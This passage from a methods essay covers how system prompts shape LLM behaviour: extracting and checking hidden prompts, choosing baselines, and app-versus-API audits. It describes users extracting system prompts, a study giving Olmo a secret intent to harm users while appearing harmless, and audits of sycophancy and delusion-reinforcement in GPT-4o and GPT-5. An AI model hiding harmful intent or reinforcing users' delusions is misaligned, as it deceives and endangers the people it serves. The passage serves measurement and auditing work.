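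The test can reject a candidate but can't confirm one. A high *p* may only mean that the researcher collected too few answers or asked questions whose answers the disputed sentence doesn't affect. The test also rejects too easily. Kröger and Barkett report that even typing errors in a prompt can change the answers enough for the test to detect, so a leaked copy could fail because of one misspelled word. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which deals with a related test, lists causes of a mismatch other than the prompt, including a compressed model, further training and a replaced model. Almost any candidate would fail against a chat app, because a researcher can't fully copy the app's tools and settings. Comparing two candidates is more useful. A researcher could run Fennick's prompt with and without the fourth sentence and see which version comes closer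 to the real assistant when customers ask about other brands.

### The end_conversation rules of Claude Fable 5.1

The same checks apply to Fable 5.1's description of the end_conversation tool, whose rules are missing from its published prompt. The model's answer to Willison included rules for abusive users and for users who ask to end the chat. In the second case, Claude first makes sure the user understands that this is permanent. The answer placed all these rules in one of several unpublished blocks, alongside notes on memory, past chats, web search and file creation.

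Outside evidence supports some of this account. The leaked Claude 4 prompt has the same structure of a core followed by tool instructions, and the rules differ from those in the published Fable 5 prompt, so the model wasn't reciting old public text. But the only evidence that the rules are in a hidden block is the model's own output. Anthropic may have trained Fable 5.1 to use the tool this way, and the model might then describe its trained habits as a passage in its prompt. The model also explained, without being asked, why the rules were missing from Anthropic's page, which suggests that the conversation had already mentioned the page and so invited such an explanation.

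Willison describes one conversation, but anyone with an account can check further. They can ask for the exact wording again in new sessions, or search a leaked copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt, such as the one Breunig used, for the same rules. They can also ask Claude to end the chat. Under the rules, Claude should first ask a question about permanence, which the old Fable 5 instruction doesn't call for. To test whether the behavior comes from the prompt or from training, a researcher could give Fable 5.1 a tool of the same name through the API, with a one-line description and no rules. If the model still asks for confirmation, it probably learned to do so in training. If it ends the chat at once, hidden text in the app is the better explanation.

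### Grok 4 Heavy's refusal

In July 2025 an anonymous subscriber asked Grok 4 Heavy, the version of Grok on xAI's $300-a-month plan, to show its system prompt. After 98 seconds it replied that it couldn't. The subscriber asked whether the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, and Grok said yes. At other times it began writing out parts of the prompt, then stopped. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, thought the report notable because xAI had claimed not to protect its prompts.

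The "yes" is weak evidence, because the question supplied the explanation and the model only had to agree. Willison later added two other possibilities to his post, one of which was a display fault. Grok's prompt apparently contains XML tags (labels in angle brackets), and the interface failed to show text that included them. Another user asked Grok to replace the brackets with underscores and received a long text that opened with Grok's usual introduction. A display fault would explain answers that broke off better than it would explain a reply saying that Grok couldn't show the prompt.

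The other possibility was that Grok 4 Heavy had searched the web and returned the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. This became more plausible three days later, when xAI said that Grok 4 had been searching the internet for answers about itself. When asked for its surname, for example, it had found a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". If the long text also came from a search, it is not evidence of what Heavy's own prompt contains, including whether that prompt requires secrecy.

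A run with web search turned off, or a passage that applied only to Heavy, could have helped decide between these explanations. Willison thought it was impossible to be sure, because users couldn't see how Heavy produced its answers. By 15 July xAI had changed the instructions, so anyone who repeated the experiment after that was testing a different prompt. The new instructions told Grok to distrust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases.

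## Choosing a baseline and what an empty system prompt shows

The prompt effect is the change in how often a behavior occurs when the prompt changes and the weights stay the same. Measuring it requires a baseline condition, the prompt setting that the others are compared against, and the choice of baseline can greatly change how large the effect looks. Suppose Fennick's assistant ends 90% of its replies with an offer of further help. The same model does so in 60% of its replies without a system prompt, and in 85% with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The effect of Fennick's prompt is then 30 percentage points compared with no system prompt, but 5 compared with the generic one.

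A common baseline is to send no system prompt and treat the result as the model's trained default. This assumes that only the user's message enters the model, that the model behaves without a system prompt as it generally does, and that the rates measured this way predict the rates under other system prompts.

### Text the researcher didn't write

With open models, whose weights anyone can download, extra text usually comes from the chat template. The Qwen2.5 template adds a default system message, which tells the model it is Qwen, to requests that don't include one. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 have no such default, as Dong, Zhang and colleagues note in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), and their providers recommend an empty prompt. A researcher who compares Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 "without a system prompt" may therefore be giving the two models different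 prompts.

Llama's template adds two lines, "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and "Today Date: 23 July 2024", which Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) quote in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They deleted both so that all their models would have comparable prompts. According to Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, the templates of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models insert the date above any system prompt the user writes.

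Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, also has a default message. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested whether a hidden prompt can be detected from ordinary-looking answers. One version of Olmo had a prompt that described a secret desire to harm the user and told it to act helpful and harmless anyway. The comparison version had "no prompt", which Amram says meant Olmo's default message. Given 30 answers at a time, the method separated the two versions with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A custom prompt normally replaces the default message. If it did here, the versions differed in that message as well as in the secret, and either difference could have helped. Amram also compared the harmful secret with a secret wish to become the user's closest friend, in otherwise identical prompts.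 The score was 0.88, which is better evidence that the content of the secret detectably affects the answers.

The opposite mistake is also possible. For *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), researchers sent the same short prompt to a dozen models, changing only the names of the assistant and its maker. The template of Olmo Think, the family's reasoning model, discards messages with the role their software assigned to the prompt, so it alone ran under its default message. The researchers reported this, but the answers alone might not have revealed it.

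A default system prompt can shape even a trivial exchange. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reproduces the reasoning of Olmo-3.1-32B-Think after a user typed only "1". The reasoning refers to a system prompt that names Olmo and its maker, gives December 2024 as the knowledge cutoff and includes a sample greeting. It ends with a decision to follow that greeting. Because the model is open, readers can easily check this account by printing the complete text that the chat template produces.

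An API does not let users check everything the model receives as input. On 15 August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through OpenAI's API, without a system prompt, and received the correct date. He then set the system prompt to "speak french" and received the date in French. GPT-5 could not have learned that day's date in training, so something had added it to the input, and the custom prompt had not removed it.

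The rest of the hidden text is unconfirmed. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted a longer version that also described the model as an assistant "accessed via an API" and set its default "oververbosity" to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison couldn't reproduce the extraction but suspected that it was accurate, because similar text had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked GPT-5 for its current oververbosity setting, the reply was about 3 out of 10. His question included the word "oververbosity" but not the number, so the reply is some evidence for that line, though it is a single reply and could have been a guess. If the line is real, anyone who measured the length of GPT-5's answers "without a prompt" that month was partly measuring the effect of an instruction to be brief.

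Companies that host other developers' models can also add text. The Qwen3 template contains no date, yet when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues called Qwen3 through OpenRouter with an empty system prompt, no tools and no internet access, its reply gave the date as 10 July 2026 and cited "your provided context". The same open weights can therefore receive different hidden text through a hosting service than on a researcher's own computer. Asking for the date is a quick test for hidden text, but a model that fails to give the date may still have received other text.

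### How much a date can change

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether the date in a system prompt affects a model's score on arithmetic questions. They gave nine open models, from 4 to 120 billion parameters, the same questions under every date of 2024, changing only the date. They confirmed that repeating a run under the same date gave identical answers. They also used a model to screen for questions whose answer depends on the date, and it found none. The table shows the difference in score between each model's worst and best date.

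| Task | Average over nine models (points) | Largest (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, three tests | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Grade-school arithmetic | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| Writing Python functions | 4.8 | 7.3 |

On multiple-choice questions, the researchers read the answer from the probabilities of a single token. On arithmetic problems, the model writes out its steps, so a small change in an early word can lead to a different calculation. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step on multiple-choice questions too, its scores varied more from date to date.

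These differences look larger than those a researcher would usually see, because they compare the worst date of the year with the best. The range widens as someone tries more dates, even if a typical day stays the same. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest across 366 dates would be about six standard deviations apart (the standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from their average). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B had a range of 2.11 points. Its standard deviation was 0.78% of its average score, or about half a point at an accuracy of 67%. Two dates picked at random would usually differ by about that much.

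The researchers also tried six wordings of the system prompt on the same model and test, including an empty prompt and "You are a helpful assistant." The variation was again 0.78%. For this model and this kind of question, the choice between an empty prompt and a short generic one matters about as much as the date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date matters more than hardware (0.48%) or batch size, the number of requests the computer processes together (0.61%). These gaps are small, and the hardware figure comes from only three types of graphics processor.

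No date consistently raised or lowered scores. When the researchers compared two models on the same test, a given date moved both scores in the same direction 51% of the time, which is what chance would produce. Scores without a date fell within the range of scores with one. The answers that changed were mostly ones the model was unsure of. Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84% on questions where the answer was the same for every date, and 42% where it wasn't. Similarly, an irrelevant word in the prompt may change a model's response to a request it refuses about half the time, but probably not to one it almost always refuses.

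Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, a closed model, through the API on 3 to 9 December 2025. They left the system prompt empty because OpenAI added the date itself. Scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, varied by up to 4 points across those days. They ran everything twice each day and got identical scores, so random variation is an unlikely cause. But they had to wait for the date to change rather than set it themselves, so anything else OpenAI changed overnight could also explain the differences. GPQA also has only 198 questions, so 4 points is about eight answers.

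They advise deleting the date from the template where possible and leaving the rest alone, or else fixing the date and reporting it. Neither is possible when a company adds the date on its own servers. A researcher comparing a baseline with another prompt through such an API can at least run both on the same day, so that the effect of a different date isn't mixed with the effect of a different prompt.

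### Whether an empty prompt is an ordinary input

Even if the system prompt really is empty, the model may not behave as it usually does. Post-training teaches a model how to respond to inputs like those in its training examples. If nearly all of those examples began with a system message, the model's response to an input without one may not resemble its behavior anywhere else.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues explain their results with a version of this idea, proposing that training with one fixed system prompt might make a model sensitive to any change in it. They regard it as support that changing the date and changing the wording produced equal variation. This result shows that Llama 3.1 8B reacts to both kinds of change, but not why. Testing the explanation would require training two copies of a model, one with a fixed prompt and one with varied prompts, and comparing how they react.

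The most relevant comparison comes from Dong and colleagues, whose test, IFEval++, has 541 tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Each task comes in ten closely related versions, and a model gets credit only if it passes all ten. The researchers ran the test with the setting each model's provider recommends, with three personas, with a Python programmer's role, and with a prompt urging the model to follow instructions well.

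The recommended setting tended to give the best results. Some personas lowered the score by up to 8.2%, and urging the model to follow instructions didn't help. The effects also differed between models. One persona clearly lowered Qwen3-8B's score but made little or no difference to Llama 3.3 70B's.

This fits the idea that models do best under the kind of prompt they were trained with, but for Qwen3 the recommended setting is an empty prompt. An empty prompt can therefore be normal for one model and unusual for another. Some chat templates have no system role, so a missing system message is normal for models that use them. Munkhbat and colleagues had to put their instructions in the user's message for such models. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how system prompts affect performance on tasks like these, and a persona might also hurt performance by distracting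 from the task.

In other experiments, models seem to do badly without a system prompt because removing it also removed useful information. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tested how well Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, classified online comments. Without a system prompt or worked examples, almost none of its answers had the required format, but almost all did when a system prompt told it to reply only "True" or "False". Scoring the first condition as the model's default would have made the model look unable to judge comments, when it mainly lacked the format instruction.

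*One Battle After Another* (2025), which tests how well models follow instructions over long conversations, has the same limitation. When the researchers removed the system prompt on 50 samples, Gemini 3 Pro's performance fell the most, while Llama 4 improved by about 2% on one measure. The prompt explained the task, so Gemini 3 Pro's performance may have fallen more because it had made better use of the explanation. The simulated users' styles also varied at random between runs, so a 2% difference is hard to interpret.

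This evidence shows that researchers can't assume an empty prompt leaves every model in its normal state, especially a model whose template usually supplies a message. It doesn't establish that an empty prompt puts models in an abnormal state.

### Whether a baseline rate carries over

The third premise is partly right, and how far it holds depends on the behavior. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use long-term memories about a user, originally used a system prompt modeled on ChatGPT's. It repeated 50 samples with prompts modeled on Claude's and Gemini's and found no systematic difference. But all three prompts left out instructions unrelated to the test, so they may have been more alike than the real ones. The paper also didn't report results for an empty prompt, so its finding supports generalizing from one general assistant prompt to another, but not from an empty prompt to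 any of them.

Refusals vary more. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight families of system prompt. Some families told the model to answer directly when possible, and others to refuse or to ask for clarification. Prompts that encourage refusals could work in two ways: by helping the model tell unsafe requests from safe ones, or by making it refuse more of both. To separate these, the researchers used signal detection theory, a way of separating how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they give one of the two answers. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and *F* is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

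*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily.

The average *c* was 0.302 under prompts that told models to refuse and 0.553 under prompts that told them to answer, and it was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models. Average *d′* differed less, at 2.46 under the answer prompts and 2.25 under prompts that asked the model to rely on evidence. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, lowering *c* from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%, so a refusal rate measured under one prompt is a poor estimate of the rate under another.

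An empty system prompt may still be useful for comparing models. In the same experiment, differences between models accounted for far more of the variation in both *d′* and *c* than differences between prompts. A model that refuses much more than another under one prompt will probably do so under others. But the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. They left the no-prompt condition out of their main statistical tests, so those tests don't show where an empty prompt would fall between "answer" and "refuse".

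*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) found instead that prompt wording mattered more than which model was used. It measured how strongly a pre-filled value draws a model's choices toward it in games where players share a common interest. Rephrasing a single sentence around that value could change its pull on the same model from weak to strong. The researchers conclude that a result from one fixed prompt applies to that combination of prompt and model, not to the model alone.

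The two studies may disagree because they cover different behaviors. Developers train models extensively to refuse harmful requests, which would leave stable differences between companies' models. They have less reason to train a particular response to a pre-filled number in a game, so the wording has more influence. If so, a single baseline reveals more about behavior that developers deliberately trained than about incidental habits. But it can mislead even about safety training, since Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better under the Claude.ai instructions than through the API with no system prompt.

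### Which baseline answers which question

Since no prompt setting is neutral for every model, the choice depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| System field omitted | What does a developer get without sending a system prompt? | The template or the provider may add text |
| Empty text | What does the model do with as little instruction as possible? | The input may be unusual for the model |
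| "You are a helpful assistant." | How do several models respond to the same short prompt? | Some models may know the sentence better from training than others |
| Vendor default | How does the model behave as its maker set it up? | Each vendor's text is different |
| Deployed prompt | What do users of the product encounter? | The result may apply only to that product |

Omitting the system prompt field and sending it empty can produce different inputs. A chat template may add its default message only when there is no system message, in which case sending an empty one prevents the default from being added. With Qwen2.5, for example, this could determine whether the input identifies the model as Qwen. If a study reports only "no system prompt", readers cannot tell whether the field was omitted or empty.

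Using "You are a helpful assistant." as a baseline lets a researcher give every model the same words. But the word "helpful" might make a model more willing to comply, which matters in a study of refusals, though hardly at all in a study of arithmetic.

Vendor defaults are reasonable for measuring what a model can do, and Dong and colleagues used them for that reason. Using them to compare values or caution is riskier. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024) lists the system messages of older chat models. Orca-2's describes it as "a cautious assistant", MPT-7B-Chat's says it will refuse to do anything harmful, and Airoboros's says it never refuses, however illegal or immoral the request. Comparing these models' refusals under their own defaults would have measured the effects of the three messages along with those of training.

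The deployed prompt is the right baseline for questions about a product. To learn what Fennick's third sentence does, a researcher would compare the full prompt with a version that lacks only that sentence. An empty prompt would also remove the shop's name and the length limit, so any of the three changes could have caused a difference in behavior. For a chat app, researchers can usually only approximate the deployed prompt.

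Showing that a model has a trained disposition requires more than one baseline, because a disposition covers a range of prompts and the empty prompt is only one of them. In the invented example, Fennick's model offered further help in 60% of replies without a system prompt and in 85% under "You are a helpful assistant." Neither prompt contains an instruction to offer further help, so if nothing else entered the input, the habit comes from training. Its strength depends on the prompt, so reporting both rates with the exact text of each prompt would describe the model better than calling either rate its default.

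## Comparing the chat app with the API

A researcher who can't copy an app's prompt can still send the same questions to the app and the API and compare the answers. Any difference may have causes other than the prompt. The app may search the web, remember earlier chats, sample its answers with different settings or pass a sensitive question to another model. It may also run a different version of the model under the same name.

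Some comparisons don't control for most of these differences. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave personality questionnaires to 22 models through APIs. They also asked 15 volunteers to give the same questionnaires to the chatbots they already used, in apps with memory. Ordinary accounts suited the study because the researchers wanted to know whether a chatbot's answers resemble its user's. But if the apps' answers differ from the API's, the cause could as easily be months of remembered chats as the system prompt.

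### Seven systems and nine benchmarks

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, controlled far more of these differences. Between March and May 2026, the Stanford team tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Six covered general abilities such as arithmetic, science and common sense. The other three tested for social stereotypes (BBQ), knowledge of specialist facts (AA-Omniscience) and sycophancy (AITA). The team put every question to both the app and the API five times.

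The researchers used new accounts, with the same subscription within each company, and turned off memory and chat history. They also turned off the tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's web search can't be turned off, so they began every Gemini question, in both the app and the API, with a request not to search. For each question, their software waited until all sessions were ready and then submitted it to all of them within seconds, so that a model update was unlikely to occur between the app and API answers. They removed the app's formatting and scored both sets of answers the same way.

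On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat app, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did better through the API, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT-5.4 Thinking). The API was also more consistent. Test-retest agreement, the probability that two runs on the same question are both right or both wrong, was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the app. Part of the app's lower consistency may reflect its lower accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, two runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which falls from 98% to about 90% as *p* falls from 99% to 95%.

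AITA raises the average gap considerably. It pairs a post by someone readers judged to be in the right with a rewritten version in which the poster is in the wrong. A model counts as sycophantic if it sides with the poster both times. The systems avoided this in 79.1% of pairs through the API and 67.2% in the app. The average gap across the other eight benchmarks was about 2.4 points. The largest gap among these was on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to, where GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in the app. But GPT-5.3 Instant scored about 3 points higher in the app on three of the nine benchmarks.

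The team's own checks leave some doubt about how stable the app was. On BBQ, three ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. Chance could explain this spread (*p* = 0.08), but the spread is about as large as the average gap between app and API. In the same check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 84% in the app, versus 93% in the main runs. Wang and colleagues do not explain this difference of about 9 points, which is far larger than the 1.5-point gap they found between app and API for that model and benchmark.

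The paper's descriptions of the BBQ runs also conflict. According to the main text, the team asked each question in a new chat, but according to an appendix, earlier questions stayed in the conversation. When the team reran BBQ with one question per chat, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.3 Instant scored almost the same as before, so the earlier questions probably had little effect on their scores.

### Adding circulated prompts to the API

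The API calls in the main comparison had no system prompt. To see how much of the gap was due to the prompt, the team added publicly circulated system prompts for five of the systems to the API calls. With these prompts, the API's test-retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was no longer distinguishable from the app's 94.8%.

The accuracy gap did not close. Wang and colleagues report that its average size, ignoring direction, was 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. Averaging their results for individual systems and benchmarks gives 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them. These figures differ from the reported averages but support the same conclusion. The table below uses the individual results.

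| System | Average gap without prompt | Average gap with prompt | Gap that shrank most | Gap that grew most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 3.9 | 7.1 | WinoGrande, 7.4 to 2.6 | HellaSwag, 3.1 to 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5.0 | 3.9 | AITA, 9.2 to 2.2 | HellaSwag, 0.6 to 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 | BBQ, 3.4 to 0.9 | AITA, 11.0 to 19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | HellaSwag, 3.3 to 0.4 | AA-Omniscience, 3.5 to 8.3 |
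| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.6 | 2.5 | AITA, 19.0 to 10.9 | MMLU, 0.4 to 3.0 |

Across the five systems, adding the prompts narrowed the average gap between the API and the app from 7.3 points to 4.7 on WinoGrande and from 2.5 to 1.4 on BBQ. It made almost no difference to the average gap on grade-school arithmetic, general knowledge or specialist facts. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a scene, the gap grew, mainly because of one result. With the circulated prompt, GPT-5.3 Instant's score through the API fell from 88.3% to 63.0%, while the app scored 91.3%. If the app had been the same model with only that prompt added, it should have scored about 63%. Either the app had a different prompt or something else in it offset the drop.

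An average gap that barely moves can also hide large prompt effects. These are the AITA scores, where a higher number means less sycophancy:

| System | API | API with circulated prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 56.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |

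For each system, the gap splits into two parts:

app − API = (app − API with prompt) + (API with prompt − API)

For Gemini, this gives −19.0 = 10.9 − 29.9. The last number is the effect of the circulated prompt, since both scores come from the API and only the prompt differs. This effect is about 30 points, larger than the 19-point gap the prompt was meant to explain. GPT-5.4's prompt brings the API's score close to the app's, Gemini's moves it past the app's, and Claude Opus's moves it further away.

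The experiment tests only whether these particular texts explain the gap, so the app's actual prompt could still be the cause. The texts may have been out of date or lacked the relevant instruction. Even an exact copy might work differently through the API if it describes tools that the API call doesn't include. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the test as a rough check on the prompt, not a reconstruction of what the app receives. A close match on one benchmark wouldn't prove much either. GPT-5.4's circulated prompt nearly reproduced the app's AITA score but left 17.6 of the 19 points on WinoGrande unexplained.

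The team also varied the API's sampling and reasoning settings for four models on BBQ and HellaSwag. No sampling setting changed accuracy significantly. The amount of reasoning mattered in one case out of eight, GPT-5.4 on HellaSwag, where scores varied by 2.2 points. But neither benchmark was among those with the largest gaps between the app and the API. WinoGrande had a 19-point gap. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% on it through the API with reasoning turned off, which suggests that about 10 of those points would remain unexplained even if the app had done no reasoning.

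### When the gap changes direction

Audits disagree about whether apps generally do worse than the API. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.3 Instant in the logged-out ChatGPT app and through the API. With web search off, the app scored 2.8 points lower than the API on BBQ. The Stanford team had found the app 2.5 points higher for the same named model on the same benchmark. The two teams used different samples of questions and different kinds of access, and the 2.8-point gap was not quite statistically significant. A difference of this size on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the product in general.

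Web search had a clearer effect on the result. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, turning search on lowered the API's accuracy from 88.5% to 80.6%, but the app's only from 85.9% to 84.4%. The app therefore scored higher than the API only when search was on. A researcher who left search on might attribute that advantage to the app's system prompt, even though it depended on search.

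Large gaps can also appear over time. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave average ratings of 74.8 through the API and 71.7 in the app. By February 2026, the API's average was still 75, but 13 of 15 app answers were 0. The steady API score suggests that something changed in the app, though this could have been its prompt, another layer or the model offered under that name. The researchers set the API's temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0 but couldn't set the app's. This might explain why the app's answers varied more, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from about 72 to mostly zeros. In February, Gemini 3 Pro rated the claim higher in the app (35.7) than through the API (15.0).

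### Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5

Tests that ask single questions can miss behavior that builds over a conversation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton-led study, examined how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The team ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, covering 14 scenarios with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in both the app and the API. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking. For the app, research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand in temporary chats.

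Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for four negative behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcing delusions) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing to a safer subject and referring the user to outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the human graders' average total per turn.

| Behavior | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
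|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All positive | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 showed slightly less through the API. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, negative behavior fell by a factor of 6.5 through the API but by a factor of 3.3 in the app. Anyone who tested only the API would therefore overestimate the improvement in the app, which is what most people used.

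Kirgis and colleagues also report that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. That ratio comes from dividing the app's score of 0.81 by the API's score of 0.02. Over the 280 API turns, 0.02 adds up to only about six strength points, so a few more referrals would have changed the ratio greatly. It is safer to say that GPT-4o almost never made such referrals through the API and sometimes did in the app.

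Each model had only 14 conversations in the chat app and 14 through the API. The 20 turns within a conversation don't count as separate tests, because Kimi K2 reacted to each reply and could magnify an early difference. Even so, GPT-4o's gap in negative behavior is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. GPT-5's gap could easily be due to chance.

The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across individual behaviors and 0.52 for the positive and negative totals. They agreed much more on referrals to help (0.68) and hardly at all on harmful advice (0.09), so the harmful advice scores deserve little weight. Inconsistent grading is more likely to hide a difference between the app and the API than to create a false one. Shared expectations could create a false difference, and comments by some graders show that they knew which model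 they were grading. But the overall pattern was the same whichever grader the team used, including GPT-5.

The audit can't identify why GPT-4o behaved differently in the app and through the API. The model showed more escalation and delusion reinforcement through the API, but the difference was largest at the start and had disappeared after turn 15. This would fit a system prompt in the app that restrains the model at first and loses influence as the conversation grows, though other layers of the app could also be responsible. OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and nothing indicates that the API does this. One research assistant noted that a GPT-4o conversation in the app "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5 than 4o". Some of the app's referrals to help may therefore have come from a different model.

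GPT-5's behavior through the API also changed over time. The team compared its early October 2025 results with those from an earlier benchmark, which had run the same 14 scenarios in mid-August. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative as positive behavior through the API. In October, positive behavior was well ahead. GPT-5 did the grading for this comparison, and human graders found a smaller lead in October, about 2.6 to 1. GPT-4o's API results barely changed between the two dates, so a change to GPT-5's endpoint is a more likely explanation than a difference in how the two teams ran the test. OpenAI describes that endpoint as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind it can change while its name stays the same.

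### What an outsider can reach

Wang and colleagues divide the path from question to answer into nine layers. The table adapts their list.

| Layer | What an outsider can control | What an outsider can test | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | The exact text | Other wordings | Any changes the app makes before sending it |
| Account and memory | New accounts, with memory and custom instructions off | Differences between accounts | Use of signals such as browser details |
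| Tools | Tools with an off switch | Results with search on and off | Some tool use, if the app doesn't show it |
| System prompt | The developer's prompt in the API | The effect of a published or leaked copy | The app's full prompt and text the provider adds to API calls, such as the date |
| Sampling and reasoning | Settings that the API offers | The effect of changing them | The app's settings |
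| Routing | Subscription and network | Differences between accounts and times of day | Experiments on users and transfers to other models |
| Model weights | The closest documented model name | Changes in behavior over time | Whether both run the same version |
| Servers | The time of the request | Very little | Hardware and how requests share it |
| Output processing | Formatting, by removing it before scoring | Very little | Filters that act before the answer appears |

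A fair comparison controls what it can and keeps the remaining layers in mind when explaining the result:

1. Choose the API model that the developer documents as the closest match to the app. Record both names, the date and all visible settings.
2. Use several new accounts with memory and custom instructions off. Turn tools off on both sides, or test them separately, and start a new chat for every question or scripted conversation.
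3. Send the same text to both at the same time, and repeat it several times. Leave the API's sampling settings at their defaults for the main comparison, and report them.
4. Remove formatting and score all answers by the same rules. Human graders shouldn't know which answers came from the app.
5. Compare the disagreement between app and API with the disagreement between repeated runs of each. On BBQ without search, Encarnación and colleagues found that pairs of API runs gave different answers 8.9% of the time and pairs of app runs 10.0%. When they paired an API run with an app run, the figure was 13.0%, so most of that disagreement would have occurred anyway.
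6. Add the best available copy of the app's prompt to the API calls. Report all three scores for each task, because an average can conceal effects that point in opposite directions.

For Claude, the sixth step can use the dated prompt that Anthropic publishes for the model, as long as web search is off in the app. The difference between the API scores with and without that prompt then measures the effect of the published text. The remaining difference between the app and the prompted API could come from any of the hidden layers, including the unpublished parts of the prompt.

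## Varying the prompt to isolate trained dispositions

Adding a published prompt to a model's API calls shows how the text affects that model's behavior. Giving the same text to a second model helps show whether the effect also depends on training.

### Two prompts and two models

Suppose a researcher wants to explain why Fennick's assistant stopped recommending brandy once its prompt included the line "The customer is 15 years old". The experiment has six steps:

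1. Define the behavior so that a stranger could score it. Here it occurs when a customer asks how to flambé a dessert and the assistant suggests one without alcohol instead.
2. Write two prompts that differ only in the text under test. *p*₀ is Fennick's usual prompt, and *p*₁ is the same prompt with the line about age.
3. Choose two models, A and B, and give both prompts to each. This makes four combinations, called cells.
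4. Ask the same questions in every cell, several times each. Alternate between the cells, so that a new date or a model update affects all four.
5. Score the answers without knowing which cell they came from.
6. Calculate how often the behavior occurs in each cell and compare the rates.

Let *B*(*w*, *p*) be the rate at which a model with weights *w* shows the behavior under prompt *p*. If *a* and *b* are the weights of models A and B, three comparisons matter:

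prompt effect on A = *B*(*a*, *p*₁) − *B*(*a*, *p*₀)

difference between the models under *p*₁ = *B*(*a*, *p*₁) − *B*(*b*, *p*₁)

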